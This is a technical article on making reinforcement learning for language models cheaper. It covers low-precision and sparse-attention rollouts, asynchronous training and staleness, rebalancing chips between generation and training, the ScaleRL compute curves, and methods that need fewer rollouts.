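The number of updates per batch may explain part of the disagreement. At the first update ρ is exactly 1, so rounding can't trigger clipping, and Qiu and colleagues made only one update per batch when they tested FP8 rollouts. In any case, using the same number format for rollouts and updates doesn't guarantee stable training.

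### FP4

NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, before scaling. Each block of 16 neighbouring numbers shares a scale factor.

*QUADS* (Zhuge, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used NVFP4 for the rollouts of a mixture-of-experts model and trained the model in BF16. The reward peaked near step 150 and then collapsed. The main cause was rounding the activations, the intermediate values the model computes for each token. Rounding the weights did less harm and was easier to fix. The generator receives an exact copy of the trainer's weights, so if the trainer rounds them the same way, both use identical numbers. But activations differ slightly between the two programs even before rounding, and rounding can enlarge the difference. If one program computes 2.49 and the other 2.51, NVFP4 rounds these to 2 and 3.

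Zhuge and colleagues therefore round only the weights in the trainer and add a second, corrective rounding for the worst activations in the generator. Their method averaged 72.9% accuracy on four tests, compared with 73.2% for BF16 and 51.4% for the uncorrected version. Rollouts ran about 16% faster than in FP8.

Using NVFP4 for both training and rollouts has had mixed results. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), FP4 training matched BF16 when the rollouts used FP8 or BF16, but the reward stagnated when the rollouts also used FP4. *miniTE* (2026) shows that the training and rollout programs can compute different probabilities even in the same format, because they add numbers in a different order and place the scales differently. With the same frozen weights and text, the probabilities for the worst 1% of tokens differed by a factor of at least 1.34 in NVFP4,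 compared with 1.14 in BF16. A more closely matched NVFP4 version trained stably for 1,000 steps but finished an average of 2.5 points below BF16 on five tests.

*QATFactory* (2026) used NVFP4 rollouts to cut generation time from 37.5 to 28.3 seconds per step, which made the whole step 1.23 times faster. The reward curve was similar to that of BF16. The method simulates FP4 rounding during training, which also helps if the developer plans to serve the model in FP4. When run in FP4, the model averaged 50.8% on five reasoning tests, compared with 48.1% for a model trained in BF16 and rounded afterwards.

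DeepSeek uses FP4 more selectively in V4. It rounds the experts' weights to 4 bits, along with the queries and keys of the sparse-attention indexer. In reinforcement learning, the trainer rounds its precise copy of each expert weight to FP4, then converts it to FP8 for the calculation. FP8 has enough range to make this conversion exact. The generator loads the FP4 weights directly, so it uses the same rounded values as the trainer. The rollouts therefore come from the model as users will run it. Activations in the experts stay at higher precision, which avoids the main problem that Zhuge and colleagues found. The lower precision reduces memory use and weight traffic.

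### Sparse attention for the rollouts alone

In the workshop paper *Sparse Attention for Efficient LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2026) tried to use sparse attention only to generate the rollouts and keep full attention in the trainer. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics.

Without further measures, answers grew shorter during training, and the runs either ended with lower accuracy or crashed. The mismatch, measured by the divergence between the two distributions, was almost a hundred times as large as staleness usually causes. It also increased with answer length, so it was worst on the long answers that sparse attention should speed up most. Importance sampling did not prevent these failures, even when combined with a method that discards badly matched tokens, because the weights were too far from 1. Selecting exactly the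 most relevant tokens kept training stable, but finding them took too long to be practical.

Zhou and colleagues needed a second training task to keep learning stable. After each policy update, they trained a small set of additional weights to make the sparse version imitate the full-attention one. They reused the existing rollouts, so this added one forward pass and a backward pass that takes fairly little compute. When the model could attend to only about 7% of the text, they also had to generate 12 or 16 rollouts per problem instead of 8 and keep the 8 with the highest rewards. With these measures, accuracy matched that of full attention.

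The reported speed-up is 1.72-fold for answers of 16,000 tokens. That measurement used 8 rollouts per problem, so it doesn't account for generating extra rollouts.

### Which savings carry over to training

| Serving method | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | Carries over unchanged, if the drafter keeps up with the policy |
| FP8 rollouts | Need importance weights; mixtures of experts may also need FP8 in the trainer, possibly with new clipping limits |
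| FP4 weights | Carry over if the trainer rounds its weights in the same way |
| FP4 weights and activations | Fail in a plain BF16 training loop; recover most or all of the accuracy with changes to the generator, the trainer or both |
| Sparse attention in the generator only | Fails even with importance weights; works if the sparse version keeps learning from the full one |

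## Why can generation get faster without the run getting equally cheaper?

In a training run, the generator adds finished rollouts to a queue, and the trainer takes them out in batches. The trainer's chips sit idle if rollouts arrive too slowly, while rollouts that arrive too fast become stale because the policy changes as they wait. Since idle chips cost as much as busy ones, faster generation makes the run cheaper only if the trainer was short of rollouts, or if the developer can use some of the generator's chips for other work.

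### One slow rollout

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every rollout in the batch to finish, and the generator waits for the new weights before starting the next batch. A straggler, a rollout much longer than the others, therefore delays both the training step and the next batch.

If a chip generates 64 rollouts together, and 63 are 5,000 tokens long while one is 50,000, the batch needs 50,000 decoding steps. For the last 45,000, the chip is processing only one rollout. It could have generated 64 × 50,000 = 3.2 million tokens in those steps, but it generated 365,000, or 11%.

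More chips would hardly shorten the wait for the straggler, because its tokens have to be generated one after another. A smaller KV cache wouldn't help much either if its main benefit is fitting more rollouts on a chip, because that lowers the cost per token in a full batch, and the straggler runs alone. Speculative decoding does shorten the wait, since it works best in small batches.

Real answer lengths vary about this much. Zhou and colleagues at AMD generated answers to math problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. More than half ended within a few thousand tokens, but a few nearly reached the limit.

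The share of empty places in a batch overstates the lost throughput, though. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, 74% of the generator's places were empty on average. Their scheduler, SortedRL, starts more rollouts than the trainer needs and stops the phase early. It cut the empty share to 5.8% when it restarted the stopped rollouts from the beginning, and to 3.4% when it resumed them. Throughput rose by 7.6% with restarting and 39.5% with resuming, whereas it would have more than tripled if it had risen in proportion to the number of filled places. Part of the gap is probably because a chip with fewer rollouts has less cache to read, so each step takes less time. Restarting also throws away text that the generator has already written.

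*RollPacker* (2025) keeps training synchronous but groups the long rollouts into a few designated rounds, so most rounds contain only short ones. Training was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with the verl framework.

### Starting more rollouts than the trainer needs

With oversampling, the generator starts more rollouts than the batch needs and discards whatever is unfinished once the batch is full. This avoids waiting for the slowest rollouts but wastes the tokens already generated for them. It also favours short answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on the first rollouts to finish, the model stopped improving early, because hard problems tend to need long answers.

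Partial rollouts avoid most of the waste. APRIL, the method of Zhou and colleagues, requests 512 rollouts, stops when 256 have finished, and saves the rest to continue in the next step. The generator's throughput rose by 24–44% with GRPO and by 8–11% with DAPO. The drawback is that a resumed rollout mixes text from two or more versions of the policy. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was mostly unchanged and sometimes higher, but no rollout in these runs spanned more than five versions.

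Resuming rollouts worked less well for Zhang and colleagues. On logic puzzles, their model's answers suddenly grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed permanently, while the version that restarted its rollouts kept learning. Resuming caused no such collapse on mathematics with a larger model.

MiniMax faced the same problem on a larger scale, because its agents' rollouts last from seconds to hours. If the trainer takes whatever finishes first, early batches fill up with short, easy tasks and later ones with hard tasks, which makes training unstable. If it takes rollouts in the order they started, one slow task blocks the queue. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a compromise in which the trainer may take any finished rollout from the oldest 30% of the queue. With 1,000 rollouts in the queue, it can take any finished one among the first 300, but it can't take the 301st until the window moves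 forward.

### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training removes the wait between generation and training by having some chips generate continuously while others train. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) added in-flight weight updates. After each update, the generator pauses briefly to load the new weights, then continues its unfinished rollouts.

In their simulation of 128 chips, the run is 1.57 times as fast when generation and training overlap as when they alternate. When they alternate, all 128 chips generate at a rate of 18.3 (in arbitrary units) and then train at 26.0. Each token has to pass through both phases, so the combined rate is 1 / (1/18.3 + 1/26.0) = 10.7. When the phases overlap, 44 chips generate at 16.9, nearly as fast as all 128 did, because each always has a full batch of 192 rollouts. The other 84 chips train at 17.1. The run can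 go only as fast as the slower phase, so its overall rate is 16.9.

Piché and colleagues used 48 H100s for generation and 80 for training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model reached the same reward about twice as fast as with conventional training, although they partly estimated the speed of the conventional run instead of measuring it on all 128 chips. *Olmo 3* reports that in-flight updates gave up to four times the throughput on the same hardware, with no loss of accuracy.

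After an in-flight weight update, the KV cache still holds keys and values computed with the old weights. Recomputing them takes time. Piché and colleagues found that keeping the old cache moved the rollouts only slightly further from the current policy, and Olmo 3's developers also kept it.

### How stale can a rollout be?

With in-flight updates, the oldest token in a rollout can be up to

maximum staleness = time to generate the longest rollout / time per training step

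updates behind, rounded up. If the longest rollout takes 20 minutes and the trainer makes an update every two and a half minutes, the first tokens are eight updates old by the time the rollout finishes. Faster decoding of each rollout makes the data fresher. A faster trainer makes it staler.

Rollouts also become staler while they wait in the queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates this staleness from the staleness that builds up during generation. Suppose the first half of a rollout came from version 100 of the policy and the second half from version 102. If it finishes at version 102, its tokens are on average one update old. If the trainer uses it at version 108, waiting has added six more. A long queue doesn't help a trainer that is already busy all the time, so those six updates of staleness bring no benefit.

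Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on staleness and found that looser limits slowed early learning, most clearly at eight updates. They addressed this by discarding surplus rollouts when the queue grew too long, starting with those that had waited longest or whose text had become much more or less likely under the updated policy. This matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. Without the filter, asynchronous training did worse in the same time. So when generation is faster than training, it can produce rollouts that are better to discard than to train on.

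No single limit on staleness suits every run. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how often the generator received new weights and found that the highest stable learning rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the interval. A developer who doubles the interval from 8 updates to 16 should therefore halve the learning rate, and may then need more updates to reach the same result. A lower rate can also just delay collapse, so a rising reward doesn't prove that a run is stable. Song and colleagues used plain GRPO without corrections for staleness, mostly on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

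Correcting for stale data helps, but how much depends on the method. In *GAC* (2026), two existing methods left Qwen3-8B 4 to 5 points below synchronous training when rollouts were 16 updates old. The paper's own method scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training, and stayed stable at 32 updates, where uncorrected GRPO collapsed. Other developers prefer to keep the data fresh. In *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a recent model, the trainer accepts data that is at most one update old. It discards anything older and waits if it has too little data, which gives up part of the speed of asynchronous training.

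### Four runs in June 2026

In RL Systems Mind the Gap, Chen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis trained large open models to repair software and measured both sides of the queue between generation and training. In all four runs, the trainer spent much of its time waiting.

| Model | Chips generating / training | Maximum length | Trainer's waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 192 / 64 H200 | 32,000 tokens | 30% |
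| GLM-5 | 128 / 128 H200 | 64,000 tokens | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 24 / 32, later 24 / 48 GB300 | 128,000 tokens | 30–60% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, partial rollouts | 64 / 32 H200 | 32,000 tokens | 60% |

The first two runs used batches of 512 rollouts, 16 per problem, and allowed rollouts up to 16 updates stale. They generated in FP8 and trained in BF16.

In the first run, the trainer could process 2.75 rollouts per second, but the generator delivered only 1.95 with three times as many chips. Answer lengths varied so much that Chen and colleagues oversampled heavily and discarded 60% of the rollouts they started. The trainer ran at 10.5% utilisation. It spent about 30% of its time waiting, but it had only a quarter of the 256 chips, so the idle time was worth about 19 chips, or 7.5% of the bill. If each side's speed scales with its number of chips, the best split would have been about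 207 chips for the generator and 49 for the trainer, which would have made the run only 8% faster.

The GLM-5 run was much further out of balance. The trainer's 128 chips sat idle 74% of the time, which wasted the equivalent of 95 chips, or 37% of the bill. In this run, 55% of the problems were too easy to teach the model anything, and the system filtered out their rollouts before they reached the trainer. Replacing those problems with useful ones would have raised the supply of usable rollouts about 2.2-fold, a larger gain than from doubling the decoding speed. The balance also shifted during the run. The average number of tool calls per rollout grew from 20 to 51, and the answers in each turn tripled in length, so a split of chips between generation and training that suited the first steps would not have suited the last.

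Chen and colleagues could not simply have moved most of the idle chips to the generator, because the trainer needs enough memory to hold the model, its gradients and the text it is processing. This memory requirement sets a minimum number of chips for the trainer, even if those chips do little work.

### Sandboxes and tools

In an asynchronous system, the generator can work on other rollouts while one waits for a tool, so the chip need not be idle. But each extra rollout needs its own KV cache and, in programming tasks, at least one sandbox.

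Sandboxes limited the third run. Chen and colleagues ran 96 to 960 rollouts at a time. At 960, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. They went down to 96, but that was too few for the generator to work efficiently, so they used 256 and 360 in later stages. One straggler still took 7,500 seconds, more than two hours. The start-up failures came from a resource limit on their account with Modal, the company that supplied the sandboxes, and the system ran reliably once Modal raised it. While the limit was in place, faster decoding would only have made the chips start waiting for sandboxes sooner.

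The fourth run shows a risk of partial rollouts that doesn't arise in mathematics. A stopped rollout leaves behind a sandbox with half-edited files. When it resumes, the newer policy has to continue from an older policy's edits, which it might not have made itself, and is then rewarded or penalized for the whole attempt. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate, but they had no matching run without partial rollouts to compare it with. Resuming also took extra computation because their software deleted each stopped rollout's KV cache, so the generator had to process all the earlier text again.

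Tool calls also limit how quickly a single rollout can finish. If a rollout makes 51 calls of 10 seconds each and spends another 510 seconds decoding, doubling the decoding speed makes the rollout only 1.33 times as fast. Piché and colleagues expect the delay from tool calls, together with the shortest possible decoding time, to become the final limit for developers with very large numbers of chips.

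### What doubling the generator's speed saves

A run might use 192 chips for generation and 64 for training, balanced so that neither group waits for the other. A new decoding method then doubles the speed of generation.

| What the developer does | Generating | Training | Duration | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chips where they are | 192 | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| Releases 96 chips | 96 | 64 | 100% | 62.5% |
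| Moves 38 chips to the trainer | 154 | 102 | about 63% | about 63% |

If the developer leaves the chips in place, the run takes just as long because the trainer is still always busy. The generator either idles half the time or fills the queue with stale rollouts. Releasing half of the generator's chips cuts the total from 256 to 160, a saving of 37.5%. Moving chips to the trainer instead saves about the same number of GPU-hours and also finishes the run sooner, if the trainer speeds up in proportion to its chips. Both savings match the whole-run formula for a phase that makes up 75% of the cost, but only because the developer rebalanced the run.

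Rebalancing takes some work. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with separate groups of chips, a developer can split the model in the way that suits each phase best, but that efficiency then depends on how the developer divides the chips and schedules rollouts of different lengths. A developer who has reserved 256 chips for a month also saves nothing by releasing 96 of them unless another job can use them.

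The two ways of rebalancing also affect staleness differently. If each rollout takes half as long, releasing chips halves the maximum staleness, because the trainer updates as often as before. Moving chips to the trainer instead makes updates 1.6 times as frequent, so the maximum staleness falls by only a fifth. But if the generator got faster by running more rollouts in parallel, each rollout takes as long as before, and moving chips to the trainer raises the maximum staleness by 60%. A developer near the algorithm's staleness limit might then have to slow the trainer down again.

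The result is different when a run starts out unbalanced. In the first SemiAnalysis run, doubling the generator's output would raise the supply from 1.95 to 3.9 rollouts per second. The trainer can use only 2.75, so the run would become 1.41 times as fast with no chips reassigned. Any further gain in decoding speed would save money only if chips were reassigned.

### Sharing text in the trainer

As generation gets cheaper, the trainer accounts for a larger share of the run's cost. In some workloads, the trainer also repeats a lot of work, because a standard trainer processes a group's shared prompt once for every rollout, while generators commonly process it only once for the whole group.

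Snowflake's *Zero Redundancy Rollouts (ZoRRo)* (2026) describes software that processes each prompt once per group in the trainer as well. For a group of G rollouts with a prompt of P tokens and answers of L tokens, the trainer's work ideally falls by a factor of

G(P + L) / (P + G · L)

Snowflake, a data company, was training a 32-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries. The prompts averaged 10,100 tokens because they describe the database, while the answers averaged only 800. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the formula gives a factor of 7.6. For a 122-token mathematics problem with 10,000-token answers, the factor is 1.01, so sharing the prompt would save almost nothing.

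By Snowflake's own measurements, weight updates became 6 times as fast and the recomputation of log-probabilities 5 times as fast. Generation became only 1.7 times as fast, through speculative decoding and reading each shared prompt's cache once for the whole group. The complete step was 3.5 times as fast, which cut the run from about five days to 36 hours on 32 H200s. These figures are consistent only if the trainer originally took about three quarters of the step, whereas generation takes most of the step in a typical mathematics run. Snowflake reports a much smaller gain of 1.4 times over verl on a public set of database questions.

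Training samples from an agent's rollout can share more than the prompt. MiniMax treats each of the model's turns as a separate training sample that includes everything before it. In a rollout with 51 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, the samples contain 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 51) = 1.33 million tokens, but only 51,000 of them are distinct. MiniMax's training system, Forge, arranges the samples in a tree and processes each shared stretch of tokens once, which reduces the number of tokens processed 26-fold in this example. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that training became up to 40 times as fast. The method is mathematically equivalent to processing the samples separately, so it doesn't sacrifice accuracy for speed as stale or low-precision rollouts do.

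This is fairly simple for M2 because it uses full attention, so each branch of the tree needs only the keys and values of its own earlier tokens. *HARTS* (Meng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that also have linear-attention layers, where a branch needs the layer's running state at the exact point where it splits off. Efficient software computes that state in chunks of fixed length and normally makes it available only at the end of each chunk. With chunks of 64 tokens and a split after token 1,000, the nearest usable state is the one after token 960, so the trainer has to process 40 tokens again. Starting a new chunk at the split would avoid the repetition but would change the rounding. When Meng and colleagues tried this, the probabilities after four or five splits differed from those of ordinary training by 32–36% more than two ordinary runs differ from each other.

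HARTS made weight updates 4.77 to 10.45 times as fast on programming tasks, excluding the time to generate the rollouts. Meng and colleagues cite measurements from another system in which updates took 40–58% of training time when the samples overlapped this heavily. If updates took that share of the time, HARTS would make a whole run about 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast. With one sample per rollout, updates took 19–32% of the time, so even instant updates would make the run at most 1.5 times as fast.

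## Do cheaper rollouts teach the model as much?

Cost to target quality, the total cost of reaching a stated level of performance, depends on how much the policy learns from each rollout as well as on what a rollout costs. In its simplest form,

cost to target quality = cost per rollout × number of rollouts needed

where the cost per rollout includes its share of scoring and weight updates.

Suppose a policy needs a million rollouts at 4 cents each, or $40,000, to reach a target score. A new method halves the price to 2 cents, but the policy learns less from each rollout and needs 2.5 million of them. The total cost rises to $50,000. The method would have saved money only if the policy had needed fewer than 2 million rollouts.

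The margin is narrower when only generation gets cheaper. If generation makes up 70% of the 4 cents, halving its price lowers the cost of a rollout to 2.6 cents, and the saving disappears once training needs 54% more rollouts.

Few papers measure both factors. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, 50 were evaluated only for gains in speed or hardware use, 17 only for reductions in the work needed for learning, and 12 for both. One had no figure. For many of the 50, the papers report that final accuracy held up, but equal accuracy after a fixed number of steps doesn't show how much compute each method used to reach it. This omission matters little for exact speculative decoding, which leaves the distribution of rollouts unchanged, but it matters more for asynchronous training, where stale rollouts can slow learning. Of the 17 asynchronous methods, 15 were evaluated only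 for speed.

### The ScaleRL curve

The largest public study of how ability grows with reinforcement learning compute comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly training a dense 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. For a fixed model and training set, they describe progress with an S-shaped curve:

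R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The standard ScaleRL run had a ceiling of 61.0%, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.92. By the formula, the model makes half of its total gain in the first 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% after twice as many, and 93% after 10,000. Another 10,000 GPU-hours bring it to only 98%.

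In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but its score was levelling off near 65%.

Solving the formula for C gives the cost of reaching a target pass rate q:

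C(q) = C_mid × ((q − R_0) / (A − q))^(1/B)

The table applies this to three of the fitted curves, assuming that the model starts at 30%.

| Set-up | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Steepness | GPU-hours to 55% | To 60% | To 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 14,000-token answers, batches of 768 | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 5,300 | 14,900 | never |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 18,800 | 30,800 | 43,400 |
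| Batches of 2,048 rollouts | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 19,300 | 33,300 | 48,900 |

The standard set-up needs by far the least compute to reach 55%, but it can't reach 62% however much compute it uses. Compute estimates for scores close to a ceiling are sensitive to the ceiling's exact value, though. Repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about two points on each ceiling, and if the standard ceiling were 63% instead of 61%, reaching 60% would take 8,400 GPU-hours instead of 14,900.

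If a new decoding method makes the whole run twice as fast without changing what the model learns, it halves the curve's midpoint in GPU-hours, along with the GPU-hours needed to reach any target below the ceiling. The ceiling stays the same, but cheaper generation can indirectly help a developer get past it by making longer answers or larger batches affordable.

### Which choices moved the ceiling

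Besides longer answers and larger batches, the objective that the trainer maximises made a large difference. Replacing DAPO's objective with CISPO, which MiniMax developed for M1, raised the ceiling considerably. Computing the output layer in 32-bit arithmetic also raised it, from 52% to 61%. A rounding mismatch between generator and trainer can therefore lower the ceiling as well as slow the run down. If a low-precision method saves 20% per step but lowers the ceiling below the target, the run won't reach the target however long it trains.

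Other choices mainly changed how fast the model learned. These included how the trainer averages the loss over tokens, how it scales the advantages, and whether it penalises long answers. Updating the generator's weights mid-rollout also helped mostly by letting the model reach a similar performance ceiling sooner.

The division is less clear than it looks. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, all the ceilings stayed within the two-point margin. Even going back to DAPO's objective mostly slowed learning, lowering the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stays the same, reaching 90% of the possible gain then takes 16% more GPU-hours. The techniques seem to compensate for one another, so a single fix matters most in a recipe that lacks the others. In the finished recipe, the 32-bit output layer made little difference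 to the 8B model but still helped a larger one.

### Why a larger model can be cheaper to train

That larger model was Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters. It passed the 8B model's performance with about a sixth of the GPU-hours. Each of its tokens takes about 2.1 times as many FLOPs, so at equal utilisation, Scout would have processed about a thirteenth as many tokens.

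The shape of the curves partly explains this. The 8B model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours and approached a ceiling of 64.5%. According to the fitted curve, the second half of that run produced only 5% of its total gain. Scout's ceiling is 71%, so it was still improving quickly when it passed the same level. A stronger model probably also wastes fewer rollouts on problems it never solves.

The comparison covers only reinforcement learning, so it leaves out pre-training and the extra compute per token that Scout needs once it is in use. But it shows why the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of reaching a given score. A developer who chose the 8B model for its cheaper rollouts would have paid six times as much for the same score.

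### A straight line or an S?

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses a simpler law for runs that are still far from their ceiling:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at some reference amount of compute C_ref, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points. The slope b depends on the model's size and on how much pre-training it had. The law is a straight-line approximation to the middle of the S-shaped ScaleRL curve, so the two agree only over a limited range. On the straight line, halving the cost of training always adds 0.3b points for the same money, whereas on the S-curve the gain shrinks as the model nears its ceiling.

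Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both laws on Qwen3-14B in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They fitted each law to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the GPU-hours. Over those first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

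A developer therefore can't always tell from the first half of a run which law the second half will follow. Predictions were also less reliable on programming and planning tests than on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had an easier task in this respect, because they predicted scores on problems held out from the training set, whereas Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks.

### Skipping problems that teach nothing

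A developer can also lower the bill by needing fewer rollouts. The obvious ones to avoid are groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent rollouts is useless with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The share of groups of eight in which every answer is correct rises from 43% at a 90% solve rate to 66% at 95% and 92% at 99%. DAPO replaces these groups, so it has to generate more groups for each useful one as the policy gets better at its training problems. The average is 1.8 groups at a 90% solve rate, 3 at 95% and 13 at 99%.

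Several methods try to predict which groups will be useless before generating them. ScaleRL permanently drops any problem that the policy has solved in at least 90% of its attempts. This requires no extra computation, but Gholipour and colleagues point out that the developer won't notice if the policy later forgets how to solve a dropped problem. GRESO, which their survey covers, keeps updating its predictions from each problem's past rewards. It needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts than DAPO-style sampling, with almost the same accuracy (61.5% against 61.3%), and the whole training run was 2.0 times as fast.

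The gap between those two speed figures is typical. Another method, MoPPS, used 75–79% fewer rollouts, a four- to fivefold reduction, but made training only 1.8 times as fast. That is about what the whole-run formula predicts if generation took a little under 60% of the training time. Most of the skipped rollouts would have been useless to the trainer anyway, so skipping them saves little time outside generation.

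### Giving more rollouts to the useful problems

Jiang and colleagues' method, VIGOR, doesn't need a history of rewards. It starts with two rollouts per problem, keeps the half of the problems whose rewards vary most, doubles the number of new rollouts for each, and repeats. In a batch of 64 problems, all 64 get two rollouts, 32 get four more, 16 get another eight, and the last 8 get another sixteen. The total is 512, the same as with eight rollouts for every problem, but half of the problems get only two and the most informative eight get 30.

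Two rollouts are weak evidence of whether a problem is useful. A problem that the policy solves half the time still gives two identical results in 50% of cases, and one that it solves 90% of the time does so in 82%. The first cut therefore keeps useful problems at a higher rate than others, but it also discards many of them.

VIGOR, which chooses problems by the variance of their rewards, reached the target accuracy on mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer rollouts than ordinary GRPO, and on programming with 1.49 times fewer. It also beat versions that chose problems at random or by difficulty, so the gain came from using reward variance. Changing the group size uniformly has much less effect. Khatri and colleagues varied it from 8 to 32 rollouts per problem, with the batch size fixed, and their curves hardly changed.

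Choosing rollouts after generation is less effective. PODS generates a large group and trains only on the rollouts with the most varied rewards, which saves training time but no generation time. When Jiang and colleagues compared PODS with VIGOR at 32 rollouts per problem, PODS needed 5.34 times as many rollouts and 3.97 times as much time to reach the same accuracy.

VIGOR runs its four rounds one after another, and each round may have to wait for its slowest rollout. This could cause delays on tasks where a few rollouts take far longer than the rest. Jiang and colleagues saw no such delay, but they worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters and problems that need only one answer. The evidence is limited in this way more generally, since only six of the 29 methods that Gholipour and colleagues credit with a measured learning gain were tested on tasks where the model interacts with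 tools or an environment.

Shortening rollouts can save as much as running fewer of them. DeepScaleR limited rollouts to 8,000 tokens at first, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000. Training took about 3,800 hours on A100 chips, compared with an estimated 70,000 at full length throughout. ESPO stops individual rollouts that look likely to fail, which cut the number of tokens by more than 20%. The model trained with ESPO scored 46.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 42.4% in a control that stopped the same share of rollouts at random.

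### When a critic pays for itself

The critic, the second network that GRPO dropped from PPO, predicts the final reward at every point in a rollout. The trainer can then credit each token with the change in the prediction that follows it. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which is a much noisier signal in a rollout of 50,000 tokens. But the critic's predictions can be wrong, which pushes the policy in a slightly wrong direction.

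Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this trade-off in a formula. The expected agreement between an update and the ideal update, where 1 is perfect, is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of rollouts in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement that would remain with an infinitely large batch. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the result above c.

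On a hypothetical task, GRPO has c = 1 and noise ν = 4,000, while adding a critic lowers ν to 500 but also lowers c to 0.8. With 128 rollouts per batch, the critic raises the agreement from 0.18 to 0.36, but with 16,384 it lowers the agreement from 0.90 to 0.79. The two methods have equal agreement at about 5,700 rollouts per batch.

The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, tested this in more than 1,200 training runs. Only 96 involved language models, and the rest used small simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. In the most relevant experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal, with up to 64 turns per rollout. Training with a critic and batches of 128 rollouts matched GRPO with batches of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO did as well as training with a critic and needed 18–29%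 less compute.

On short mathematics problems, GRPO needed batches of 256 and 1,024 rollouts to match two versions of PPO that relied only lightly on the critic, compared with 2,048 in the terminal tests. Longer and more complex tasks raised the batch size GRPO needed to catch up. On the pendulum task, when episodes lasted 5 actions, GRPO overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic at a batch size of 4. When episodes lasted 200 actions, it needed a batch size of 65,536. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) also found that simpler baselines could not match a critic on long control tasks.

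So a critic looks most useful to a developer who trains agents on a small budget. In the terminal tests, the critic still led with batches of 512 rollouts, the size SemiAnalysis used in its software repair runs, but SemiAnalysis trained far larger models. The terminal result also comes from only one training run per setting, and the critic had access to the tests that graded each task. Wei and colleagues counted only the GPU time that each part of the system needs, so idle chips and the sandboxes' processors would add to both costs.

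Cheaper generation favors GRPO more at large batch sizes. Generation made up about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in the terminal runs. If it became twice as fast and the critic still took the same number of GPU-hours, GRPO's advantage at the largest batch size would grow from 18–29% to about 27–40%. At small budgets the critic should keep most of its advantage, because fewer rollouts also mean fewer updates. A critic that needed less compute would help in both cases. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* replaces the full-sized critic with several small "mini-critics", each trained on a different part of the training problems.

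### Combining fewer rollouts with faster ones

Halving the number of rollouts usually saves more than generating them twice as fast, because it also halves scoring, tool calls and updates. The table assumes that generation accounts for 70% of a run's cost.

| Change | Generation | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Generation twice as fast | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Half as many rollouts | 35 | 15 | 50 |
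| Half as many rollouts generated, same number used for training | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Half as many rollouts, generated twice as fast | 17.5 | 15 | 32.5 |

The fourth row describes methods that only skip groups the trainer would have ignored. They save what faster decoding saves, plus the scoring and sandbox time of the skipped rollouts, which can be substantial in programming tasks.

In the last row, the two changes together reduce the cost to 32.5% of the original, which is 65% times 50%. This holds only if neither change weakens the other, which researchers have rarely checked. Gholipour and colleagues sorted the 80 methods into seven families. They found measurements of the added gain from combining families for only two of the 21 possible pairs.

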